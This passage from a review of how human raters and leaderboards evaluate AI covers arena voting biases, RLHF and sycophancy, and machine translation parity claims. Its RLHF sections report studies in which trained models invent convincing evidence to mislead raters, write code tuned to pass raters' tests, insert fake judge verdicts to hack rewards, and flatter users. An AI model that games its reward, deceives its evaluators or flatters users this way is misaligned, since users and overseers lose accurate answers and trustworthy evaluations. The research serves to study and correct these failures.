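Many of these features occur together (long answers tend to have more lists and bold text), so the analysis can't cleanly separate their effects. In the two results that held up best, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11.0% higher odds of winning, and one with a more varied vocabulary had 16.8% higher odds. In an otherwise even contest, these differences would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6% and 53.9%, respectively.

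Effects this small on a single vote can still move a model many places on a crowded leaderboard. The bold text adds about 18 rating points, more than twice the 7 points that model A gained from its greater accuracy in the earlier example. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3, which writes more concisely, rose 43.

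To test whether these large shifts make the rankings a better measure of ability, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use human preferences. Across 38 models, the unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.70, and adjusting for everything lowered it to 0.64. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, although none of the differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

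The benchmarks also leave out some of the models whose rankings changed most. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Neither was among the 38, so the comparison can't show whether those changes improved the ranking.

### Is style a bias or part of quality?

Style control is a correction only if voters are wrong to care about style. Someone who asks how to treat a burn may be better served by an answer that puts the first step in bold, because they can find it quickly, and a longer answer may be more complete. Adjusting for these features then removes some of the quality that the vote was supposed to measure. But if a model wins votes by scattering bold text over mediocre answers, the unadjusted ranking overstates how good those answers are.

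Zilinskas and colleagues could not determine how much each explanation contributes. Models with higher unadjusted ratings format their answers more, with a correlation of 0.60. This could mean that good models organise their answers well or that formatting raised their ratings. The formula also gives useful and useless bold text the same average weight.

Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when users voted after one question, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after two or more. The figure for vocabulary barely changed. Users may rely on visible structure when they have little else to judge by. But users also choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways. An experiment could test whether formatting itself wins votes by showing voters the same content with formatting added or removed at random. Deciding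 whether formatting should count would still require a judgment about what makes an answer good.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right, since readers can tell from a large gap between them that a model's position depends on presentation. The best adjustment may also depend on the task. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena found in August 2025 that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it went back to unadjusted ratings for search by default.

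### Voters become harder to please

Arena voters can choose the better of two answers, which is a relative judgment, or reject both as bad, which depends on a standard they bring with them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined whether either kind of judgment changed over time. They used 1,260,967 votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions were fixed, so that a change in the votes could not simply reflect an updated model.

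The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall and, for the same pair of models, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all fourteen pairs that were often compared in both years. In 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. The stronger model's share had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when there were far fewer votes and models.

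The rise also appeared on easy English prompts, at 1.30 points a month, so a shift to harder questions would not fully explain it. It did not come only from new voters with higher standards, because rejections by the same voters, identified by network address, rose by 1.90 points a month. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote.

The models on the site improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%), so the rejection rate did not reflect the improvement.

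Voters may have demanded more of an answer, or they may have read more closely and found more flaws. Closer reading would probably also have helped them pick the stronger model more often. That rate stayed flat in 2024, which is weak evidence that voters demanded more. The flat rate is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because Chen and colleagues define the stronger model as the one with the higher Bradley–Terry rating, which comes from the same kind of votes. Voters stayed consistent with one another, but they could have shared a preference for well-formatted answers that contained errors.

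Chen and colleagues correct for the drift with frozen reference models. To assess one model, they measure how much the rejection rate shifted from month to month across all pairs of reference models that don't include it. They then subtract that shift from the change in the model's own rejection rate. Suppose voters reject both answers in 18% of a model's comparisons in January and 26% in June, while rejections of the reference pairs rise from 17% to 24%. The shift in voters accounts for seven of the eight percentage points, and the remaining one may be due to the model.

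Across 18 frequently judged models, this method reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. It requires an arena to keep offering some old models after most visitors have lost interest in them. A developer should remove the drift when checking whether a model has deteriorated, but not when checking whether today's users are satisfied. Drift also affects anyone who trains models on human judgments of acceptability, because a label from 2023 reflects a lower standard than one from 2024.

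### When two models are nearly the same

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that a 50-point lead means the same thing against any opponent, because it gives each chatbot a single rating. This assumption fails for closely related models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that votes between such models are more lopsided than their ratings imply. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, but the two models' results against shared opponents implied a win rate of 60.3%. These win rates correspond to rating gaps of about 105 and 73 points, respectively.

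Two answers from unrelated models differ in many ways, and voters weigh those differences according to taste, which brings the result closer to even. Related models share most of their habits, so the vote depends on the few respects in which they differ, and the better model wins more consistently. To measure this, Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier k to the formula:

log-odds that A wins = k × (β_A − β_B)

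For unrelated models, k is 1. Across about 1.1 million decisive votes from 2023 and 2024, the estimated k was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. The estimate for versions is the least certain because it drops to about 1.2 when ties are counted. Votes from 2025 show a weaker effect in the same direction. Related models also tie more often, so voters tend either to see no difference between them or to agree on which is better.

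The correction hardly changes the leaderboard because most votes are between unrelated models. No model moved by more than three places. The correction matters more to a company comparing a new version of its model with the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between two versions gave the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points no matter how many there were.

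### The Leaderboard Illusion

All these problems would exist even if every company entered one model and accepted its score. But in April 2025, Singh and colleagues argued that Arena let some companies test several unreleased models under false names and publish only the score they liked. They drew on records of two million Arena votes and their own monitoring of the site. Meta had 27 such variants on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and their investigation grew out of Cohere's experience there.

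Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical. With 1,000 votes each, ratings have a standard error of about 11 points. On average, the highest of 27 ratings would be about two standard errors above the true value, so luck alone would add about 22 points. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by entering the same model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

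In *Our response*, Arena objected that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals and differed only by chance. That is true, but a company that can choose the higher score benefits from chance differences. Arena's better objection concerned the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and elsewhere in the paper they put it at about 50 points from twenty. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

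New votes remove the luck, but variants usually differ, so a company that tests 27 of them can gain a lasting advantage by finding the one voters like best. Arena considers this good because it helps companies identify their best models. Whether Arena is right depends on whether votes track quality, since private testing will select for bold text if voters reward it.

Meta, for example, entered a Llama 4 model that was different from the one it released to the public. The platform said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The next section covers this kind of training.

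The two sides also disagreed about data. Companies can collect the prompts that visitors send to their models, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

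Another dispute was mostly about definitions. Arena accused Singh and colleagues of putting open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. But the researchers had counted fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models with downloadable weights (29.7%), which together make up nearly 39%.

### What arenas have changed

Arena has since adopted some of the remedies. In July 2025 it began to give less weight to comparisons involving models that appear often, so that heavily promoted models don't dominate the calculation. It also strengthened its filter for excess copies of common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It did the same for its filter for conversations in which visitors try to make a model reveal its name. In September 2025 it added a filter for people with anomalous voting patterns and began labeling models it had tested before release "preliminary" until enough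 new votes arrive.

The label addresses luck in private testing, but Arena still lets companies test several variants and withdraw an unreleased model. Arena has not followed Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, which was to publish every score permanently.

New ways of collecting votes have brought new biases. In 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena now adjusts for both biases. The second may partly reflect a preference for a familiar style, which would raise the same dilemma as bold text.

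In November 2025, Arena also introduced rankings for eight occupational categories, including law and medicine, and a ranking called Arena Expert, which uses only the most demanding 5.5% of prompts. "Expert" refers to the prompts, since Arena does not check voters' qualifications. Someone who asks a highly specific question about tax law probably knows more about the subject than the average visitor, but may be asking because they don't know the answer. Narrow categories also need much more traffic. To collect the 9,500 expert-level votes needed to detect a 10-point lead, Arena would need about 173,000 votes in total between the same two models.

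Scale AI's Showdown comes closer to using expert voters because it takes users' professions from their résumés. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 100,000 of its comparisons and found that profession affects which models people prefer. Lawyers and engineers may prefer different models because they notice different errors or because they want different things. Only comparisons with known correct answers could separate these explanations. Some evaluations of professional work recruit experts as graders for this reason.

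Arena's newest rankings rely less on votes. Since June 2026 it has also ranked AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, by what happens during real sessions, such as whether users download the resulting files, ask for another attempt or correct the agent. These signals also need careful definition. One originally credited agents for fixing a mistake after a correction, so an agent that made no mistakes got no credit. Arena changed the formula in September. Users' behaviour can reveal dissatisfaction that a quick vote would miss, because some faults appear only when people try to use the work. But it doesn't reveal errors that users fail to notice, such as a wrong figure in a spreadsheet they download.

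## Training a model on the approval of human raters

Companies also use human ratings to train models, as Meta did with the Llama 4 version it customised for Arena. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training makes the first model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Raters' mistakes matter more in training than in evaluation, because the model can learn to make the kinds of errors that raters miss.

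### How approval and accuracy come apart

A rater's false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater accepts as right. It depends on the outputs as well as the rater. In this invented example, a model answers 200 questions and gets 100 wrong, both before and after training. Raters approve 20% of wrong answers with a clumsy argument and 60% of those with a smooth one. Before training, 75 of the wrong answers are clumsy and 25 are smooth, so the false positive rate is 30%. After training, all 100 are smooth, and the rate is 60%.

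| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 30% | 60% |
| All answers that raters approve | 55% | 70% |
| Approved answers that are right | 73% | 57% |

The raters apply the same standards in both columns. Training would also reward the model for getting more answers right, since raters approve correct answers most often. But if the questions are too hard for the model, it may be able to earn more approval only by arguing better.

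Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far training shifts a model's behaviour in an idealised case:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose 20% of a model's answers have some trait, such as agreeing with the user's mistake, and the trait earns one extra point of reward. If β is 1, training multiplies the odds of the trait by about 2.7, which raises its share to 40%. If β is 2, its share rises to 65%. Training can therefore turn a small bias in the ratings into a large one in the model.

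### A controlled test with human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran what appears to be the first controlled test of this effect on people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each one and could write and run their own tests.

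The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's verdicts on similar arguments. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This imitated the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | False positive rate | Raters' overall error rate |
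|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In the second, raters were less accurate than chance after the training. The false positive rates are based on only about 100 wrong outputs per model, so each increase is uncertain by roughly 13 points either way, but all three are larger than that. The programming result is the least certain because it depends on ten raters, nine of whom made more errors after the training (p = 0.049).

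Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, it argued consistently for one answer and invented more convincing evidence. Training also made the programs harder to read and better at passing the raters' own tests. One of the trained model's programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the rater's first test. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

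Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward for correctness and had people judge the results on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than in the first training. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused most of the earlier increase. In the reading task, however, the new reward depended only on the choice of answer, so the arguments remained unconvincing and raters often answered "unsure", which counted as not approving. A company that chose between the models by approval alone could have picked the one that had learned to persuade.

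### Does this happen in ordinary training?

The models were small even for 2024, and raters had very little time. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, so raters could read perhaps a fifth of it within the time limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether more time or more skilled raters would change the result.

A more serious criticism concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, which was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The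 code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

Wen and colleagues told the critics that these limits were part of the design, since real raters also work with limited information. This is a reasonable defence of the limits on the reward model, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer, which a developer would normally try to avoid.

Chandna and colleagues retrained the Arena-votes version with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text, but it did not return in a control experiment that cut the passages again and kept the other changes, even though accuracy stayed near chance. The newer model or the new instructions must therefore have contributed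 to the fix. They did not repeat the human ratings or retrain the other two versions.

The original numbers are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. The results still show that a model can learn to fool people when trained on a reward that cannot detect its errors. This matters most for tasks where real raters can't check the answer either.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found the same pattern with a much stronger model and a judge that could see the whole problem. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, and a weaker AI model, Flash Lite, judged whether its final answers were right. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth. The model learned to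 insert comments that impersonated the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Letting the judge compare two solutions, as arena voters do, made this failure appear sooner.

A person would probably not fall for a fake verdict in the middle of a proof, so this experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how badly it would affect human raters. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, but its responses on the Marketplace benchmark contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

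### Learning to flatter

One way to win approval is to agree with the rater. Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with a user who is wrong. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. When the researchers drew several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

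Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because that person may believe the mistake in the question. They did not test this. If they are right, feedback from users, such as arena votes and clicks on a chatbot's thumbs-up button, is riskier than feedback from hired raters.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

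The update had looked good on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had no release test for flattery and launched the update because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong. In Fortune (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that sycophancy went against the company's published guidelines for the model.

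User trials were a poor check on this update because OpenAI judged their results partly by thumbs-up ratings, which were also part of the reward. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model scores higher on both. The testers' vague unease was more useful because it did not depend on those ratings. However, OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and the company did not publish a comparison with the thumbs ratings removed, so how much they contributed to the flattery is unknown.

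OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds to block a release, even when user trials look good and the only evidence against the model is testers' impressions. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a later study of Anthropic's Claude, suggests that the incentive is not specific to OpenAI. It analysed 1.5 million conversations from December 2025 for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential to distort beliefs in only 0.076% of them, most often because Claude validated what users already believed. Users gave thumbs-up ratings more often than usual to conversations with signs of potential distortion.

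### Rewards from checkable results

The most direct remedy is to reward correct results instead of approval. A computer can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or run a program against tests. When Kenton and colleagues replaced the AI judge with an automatic answer check, peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.3%.

But an automatic check only catches the errors it tests for. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the programming reward was an automatic check with just two simple tests, and training on it led the model to write programs that looked right but failed other tests. A check on the final answer can also reward a lucky guess or a flawed derivation. And many questions people ask chatbots, such as how to handle a quarrel, have no answer that a program could look up.

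To counter flattery, Shapira and colleagues propose penalising the model whenever it agrees with a user's false belief. In the earlier example, where agreement earned one extra point, a one-point penalty would stop training from making agreement more common, but would not remove the initial 20%. The method also needs software that reliably recognises agreement, even when the user only hints at an opinion, and a model could learn to exploit that software's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty.

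### Better-equipped raters

Raters could also have more time or better tools. More time should help when they have had no chance to read the material, but no experiment described here varied the time limit. Explanations are riskier because they can persuade raters to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked five groups of 25 high-school graduates to judge AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The table covers four of the groups, and its last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracy figures.

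| What raters saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% | 0.2 |
| An argument for it | 75% | 58% | 0.5 |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.6 |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |

Judging by the d′ values, the model's reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as much as the arguments for and against did. This doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the arguments helped. The reasoning made people more willing to accept any answer, while the two-sided arguments were the only aid in the table that reduced acceptance of wrong ones. With about 200 judgments per group, even the gap in accuracy between the best groups (60%) and the group with no explanation (54%) could be due to chance. A later section covers a related tool, AI critics that look for errors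 in an answer.

### Checking the raters

Raters are unlikely to discover their own false positive rate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five difficult questions with an AI assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

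A company can supply the missing feedback by mixing in items with known answers. This also lets it estimate accuracy from approval:

accuracy = (approval − false positive rate) / (approval of right answers − false positive rate)

In the invented example, approval after training is 70%, the false positive rate is 60% and raters approve 80% of right answers. The formula gives the correct accuracy, (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 50%. If the company had measured the false positive rate only before training, it would use 30% and get (70 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 80%. It would conclude that the model had improved greatly when it had not improved. The audit therefore has to use outputs from the newly trained model, and company staff must repeat it as training continues.

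Measuring a false positive rate near 50% to within five points takes about 385 answers independently confirmed as wrong. Confirming errors is easy in mathematics, but for medical or legal advice it takes experts a lot of time, and a rate measured on mathematics problems may not apply to medicine or law.

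## Machine translation and the claim of human parity

Machine translation researchers faced the problem of unreliable raters well before chatbots became popular. In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that Microsoft's system translated news as well as professional translators did. Critics soon showed that this result depended on who rated the translations and how much text the raters saw. The field adopted most of the critics' methods, and under these methods human translators again scored higher than machines for a few years. By 2025, machines were outscoring the human translation in most of the language pairs tested in the field's main competition.

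### The 2018 claim

Hassan and colleagues used Chinese news from the 2017 round of WMT, an annual competition and conference on machine translation. Bilingual raters saw one sentence at a time with an English translation and scored the translation from 0 to 100. On average, the machine's translations scored about the same as those by professionals and significantly higher than those by non-professionals hired online.

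The paper gives two definitions of parity. In the first, a machine reaches parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be equivalent in quality to a human's. The second turns this into a statistical test, which a machine passes if there is no statistically significant difference between its scores and the human scores. This test has the weakness of null results described in the first section, because collecting fewer ratings makes parity easier to reach. But the averages were close here, and the more damaging criticism was that the raters had little chance of noticing the machine's mistakes.

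### Whole documents, professional raters and original texts

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose the better of a human and a machine translation of either a single sentence or a whole document. When the translators judged accuracy on single sentences, they chose the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, which is not a significant difference. On whole documents, they chose the human 52% of the time and the machine 37%. They preferred the human translation's fluency in both conditions, more strongly for documents.

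Professionals rated the translations in both conditions, so the change in their judgments of accuracy came from the added context. Some errors are invisible in a single sentence. If a translation gives a company one name in the first paragraph and another in the third, each sentence looks fine by itself. Chinese often omits pronouns, so a rater who sees only one sentence may not know whether "he" should be "she".

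In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral and colleagues (2018) found another problem with the test. About half of the Chinese texts were translations of English articles, so the machine was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier to translate again. When they used only texts originally written in Chinese, the evidence no longer supported parity. As raters, professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did and separated human from machine translations more clearly.

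Document context was therefore enough to make raters prefer human translation on accuracy again, and using original texts and professional raters each revealed more of the gap. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) took the same approach to three language directions in which WMT's 2019 results had suggested that machines equalled or beat people. With more context and better raters, only the claim of parity for English to German held up. The paper also objected to showing raters a reference translation, because they may then mark down a second human translation just for using different words.

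### Marking errors instead of giving an impression

A score out of 100 doesn't reveal what the rater noticed. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), raters mark each faulty stretch of a translation, assign it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and label it minor or major. A formula then calculates the score. In the simple version that Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) use in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, it is:

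score = 5 × (number of major errors) + (number of minor errors)

Lower scores are better. Suppose a German newspaper reports: "Die Ministerin trat am Montag zurück, nachdem sie die Vorwürfe wochenlang bestritten hatte." This means that the minister resigned on Monday after denying the allegations for weeks. A machine produces:

"The minister stepped back on Monday after denying the allegations since weeks."

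The rater marks "stepped back" as a major mistranslation (5 points), because the reader will not learn that she resigned, and "since weeks" as a minor grammatical error (1 point), for a score of 6. Another machine's translation is "The minister has resigned on Monday after denying since weeks the allegations." It has three minor errors (the tense, "since weeks" and the word order) and scores 3. With its lower score, the second translation ranks higher although it reads worse, which is reasonable for news and perhaps less so for a novel.

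In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators use MQM to evaluate the best systems from WMT's 2020 competition, with whole documents in view. Their ranking differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' scores. Unlike the crowd workers, the professionals clearly preferred the human translations.

MQM is slow, however, with 36 subcategories in its core version and about 200 in the full one. WMT now mostly uses a shorter protocol, Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which raters mark minor and major errors without categorising them and then score the passage from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first is supposed to make the score more reliable, but only the score counts towards the ranking.

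### How the human reference did in 2025

By 2025, WMT had adopted most of the critics' recommendations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the source texts were originals and raters judged translations within whole documents. For news, speech and social media, the organisers also selected the texts that a model predicted would be hardest to translate. Raters used MQM for two language pairs and ESA for the rest.

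Fifteen language pairs included a human translation. At least one system scored significantly higher than the human translation in nine of them, leaving it in the top group in six. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro equalled or surpassed the human translation in ten pairs. The table shows some of the ESA results, with the correlation between raters who scored the same passages.

| Language pair | Human translation | Best system | Agreement between raters |
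|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 0.69 |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 0.53 |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 0.28 |
| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 0.23 |
| English–Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 0.57 |
| English–Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 0.36 |

The human translations came from professional agencies, and different sponsors paid for different languages, so their quality probably varied. Kocmi and colleagues point out that agencies may not check such work as thoroughly as a published book or a sworn legal translation. Beating the reference means beating one commercial translation of a difficult text, which is impressive but doesn't show that a machine is better than the best translators.

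Agreement between raters ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. At a correlation of 0.23, one rater's score for a passage is a poor predictor of another's. The averages can still be informative, because each system received about 400 ratings and individual quirks partly cancel out. High agreement isn't always a sign of careful reading either, since many systems answered in Modern Standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian, an error any Egyptian reader would notice. In Maasai, where the raters agreed least, even the human translation scored below 10 out of 100, so Gemini's narrow win over it means very little.

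Some raters also worked very fast. The English–Ukrainian raters spent 0.3 seconds per source word, or about 200 words a minute. That is close to normal reading speed for a single text, yet they had to read both the original and the translation and mark the errors.

The type of rater seems to have mattered, as it did in 2018. Professional translators, or in two cases a mix of translators and linguists, rated six of the fifteen pairs, and the human translation was in the top group in five of those. In the other nine pairs, where the raters were a paid online crowd or university linguists, researchers and students, it was in the top group only once, in Egyptian Arabic. A split this uneven would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. But the comparison was made after the results were known, and the languages differ too. Machines have far less Icelandic and Estonian text to learn from than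 Russian, so human translators may really have been further ahead of machines in the languages that professionals rated.

A closer look at Serbian supports the opposite conclusion. A translation researcher found that the official raters had overlooked non-existent Serbian words and marked correct passages as errors, so she re-annotated 40 documents. The human translation did better against the other systems than in the official ranking, but Gemini still clearly beat it. She also marked passages that departed from the original wording and sounded completely natural, which error counts ignore. These made up about 4.2% of the human translation, 3.5% of Gemini's and 5.7% of the output of GemTrans, a mid-ranked system that also made many grammatical mistakes.

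### Fewer human translations to compare with

For its 2026 competition, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to create references by correcting machine output (post-editing) and announced that many language pairs would have no human reference. It also planned "contrastive" evaluation, in which raters see competing translations of the same text together.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the published ratings for sixteen pairs. Among 44 entries, translations that people wrote from scratch had the highest average rating. Post-edited translations ranked eighth if every passage counted equally and second if every document did. The rankings differ because a spoken recording counted as one passage, while a software document could contain dozens. Recordings therefore made up about a fifth of the passages but two thirds of the documents in the sample used to show the effect.

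Human translation ranked first, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Human versions existed for only six of the sixteen language pairs, so their average covers different texts from most systems' averages. A fair comparison would use only passages that both a person and the system had translated. Kanojia and colleagues made this comparison for their own entry, which scored 5.7 points below the human translations made from scratch, but not for the strongest systems.

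Post-editing also makes the reference partly a machine's work, because a translator who starts from a machine's draft will keep many of its choices. If another machine ties with that reference, the tie doesn't show whether machines translate as well as people. In the ten pairs with no human version of any kind, parity can't be tested at all.

### Metrics that agree with people as well as people do

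WMT also uses metrics, programs that score translations automatically. Researchers judge a metric by how closely its scores match those of human raters. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues found that some metrics outperformed crowd workers when both were judged against professional annotations. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) ranked human raters alongside metrics, using other raters' judgments as the standard. They found that the best metrics often ranked level with the human raters or above them, but they urge caution about calling this parity.

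One reason for caution is that a metric can agree with a rater and still be wrong. Imagine a passage with ten errors, of which the rater who sets the standard marks six. A second, equally good rater independently marks six as well. On average, 3.6 of these match the first rater's, so the second rater appears to find 60% of the errors. A program that has learned to imitate the first rater could mark the same six and get a perfect score. A judge who found all ten would be penalised for four false alarms. Once metrics agree with the standard as well as people do, a higher score may mean that a metric is more accurate or that it copies the raters' omissions more closely.

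Metrics also become less reliable when developers use them to choose translations or train systems, for much the same reason that reward models do. In 2025, a Tencent system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every human-rated language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Its developers had trained it to score well on metrics similar to those in the ranking, but human raters placed it well below the best systems in several languages. In Icelandic, for example, they gave it 63.2 and Gemini 77.6.

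Kanojia and colleagues found a cruder failure when they had seven models translate WMT's 2026 texts and used metrics to pick the best candidate for each document. For 54 of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, the selected translation was in another language, nearly always fluent Russian. Adding a language check solved that problem, but the metrics were still a poor way to choose among good candidates. MetricX, the one the team relied on most, gave its best average score to TranslateGemma, a specialised translation model. Among the translations the team selected, human raters gave TranslateGemma's an average of 54 and Gemini's an average of 81.

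This doesn't contradict Proietti and colleagues. A metric can agree well with people over a wide range of systems because it separates good translations from terrible ones, and still be nearly useless for choosing between two good ones. On WMT's 2025 data, MetricX picked the same winner as human raters in 58% of translation pairs, not much better than the 50% from guessing.

Newer evaluators use large language models and come closer to expert raters. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) presents one that detects errors about as well as professional translators and ranks translations better than less qualified raters, at roughly a twentieth of the cost of experts. But it is still scored against experts' annotations, so it would get no credit for finding an error the experts missed. To find out whether it had surpassed them, researchers would have to plant errors in the translations beforehand or ask other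 experts to check the disputed cases.

### What slower and better-qualified raters still find

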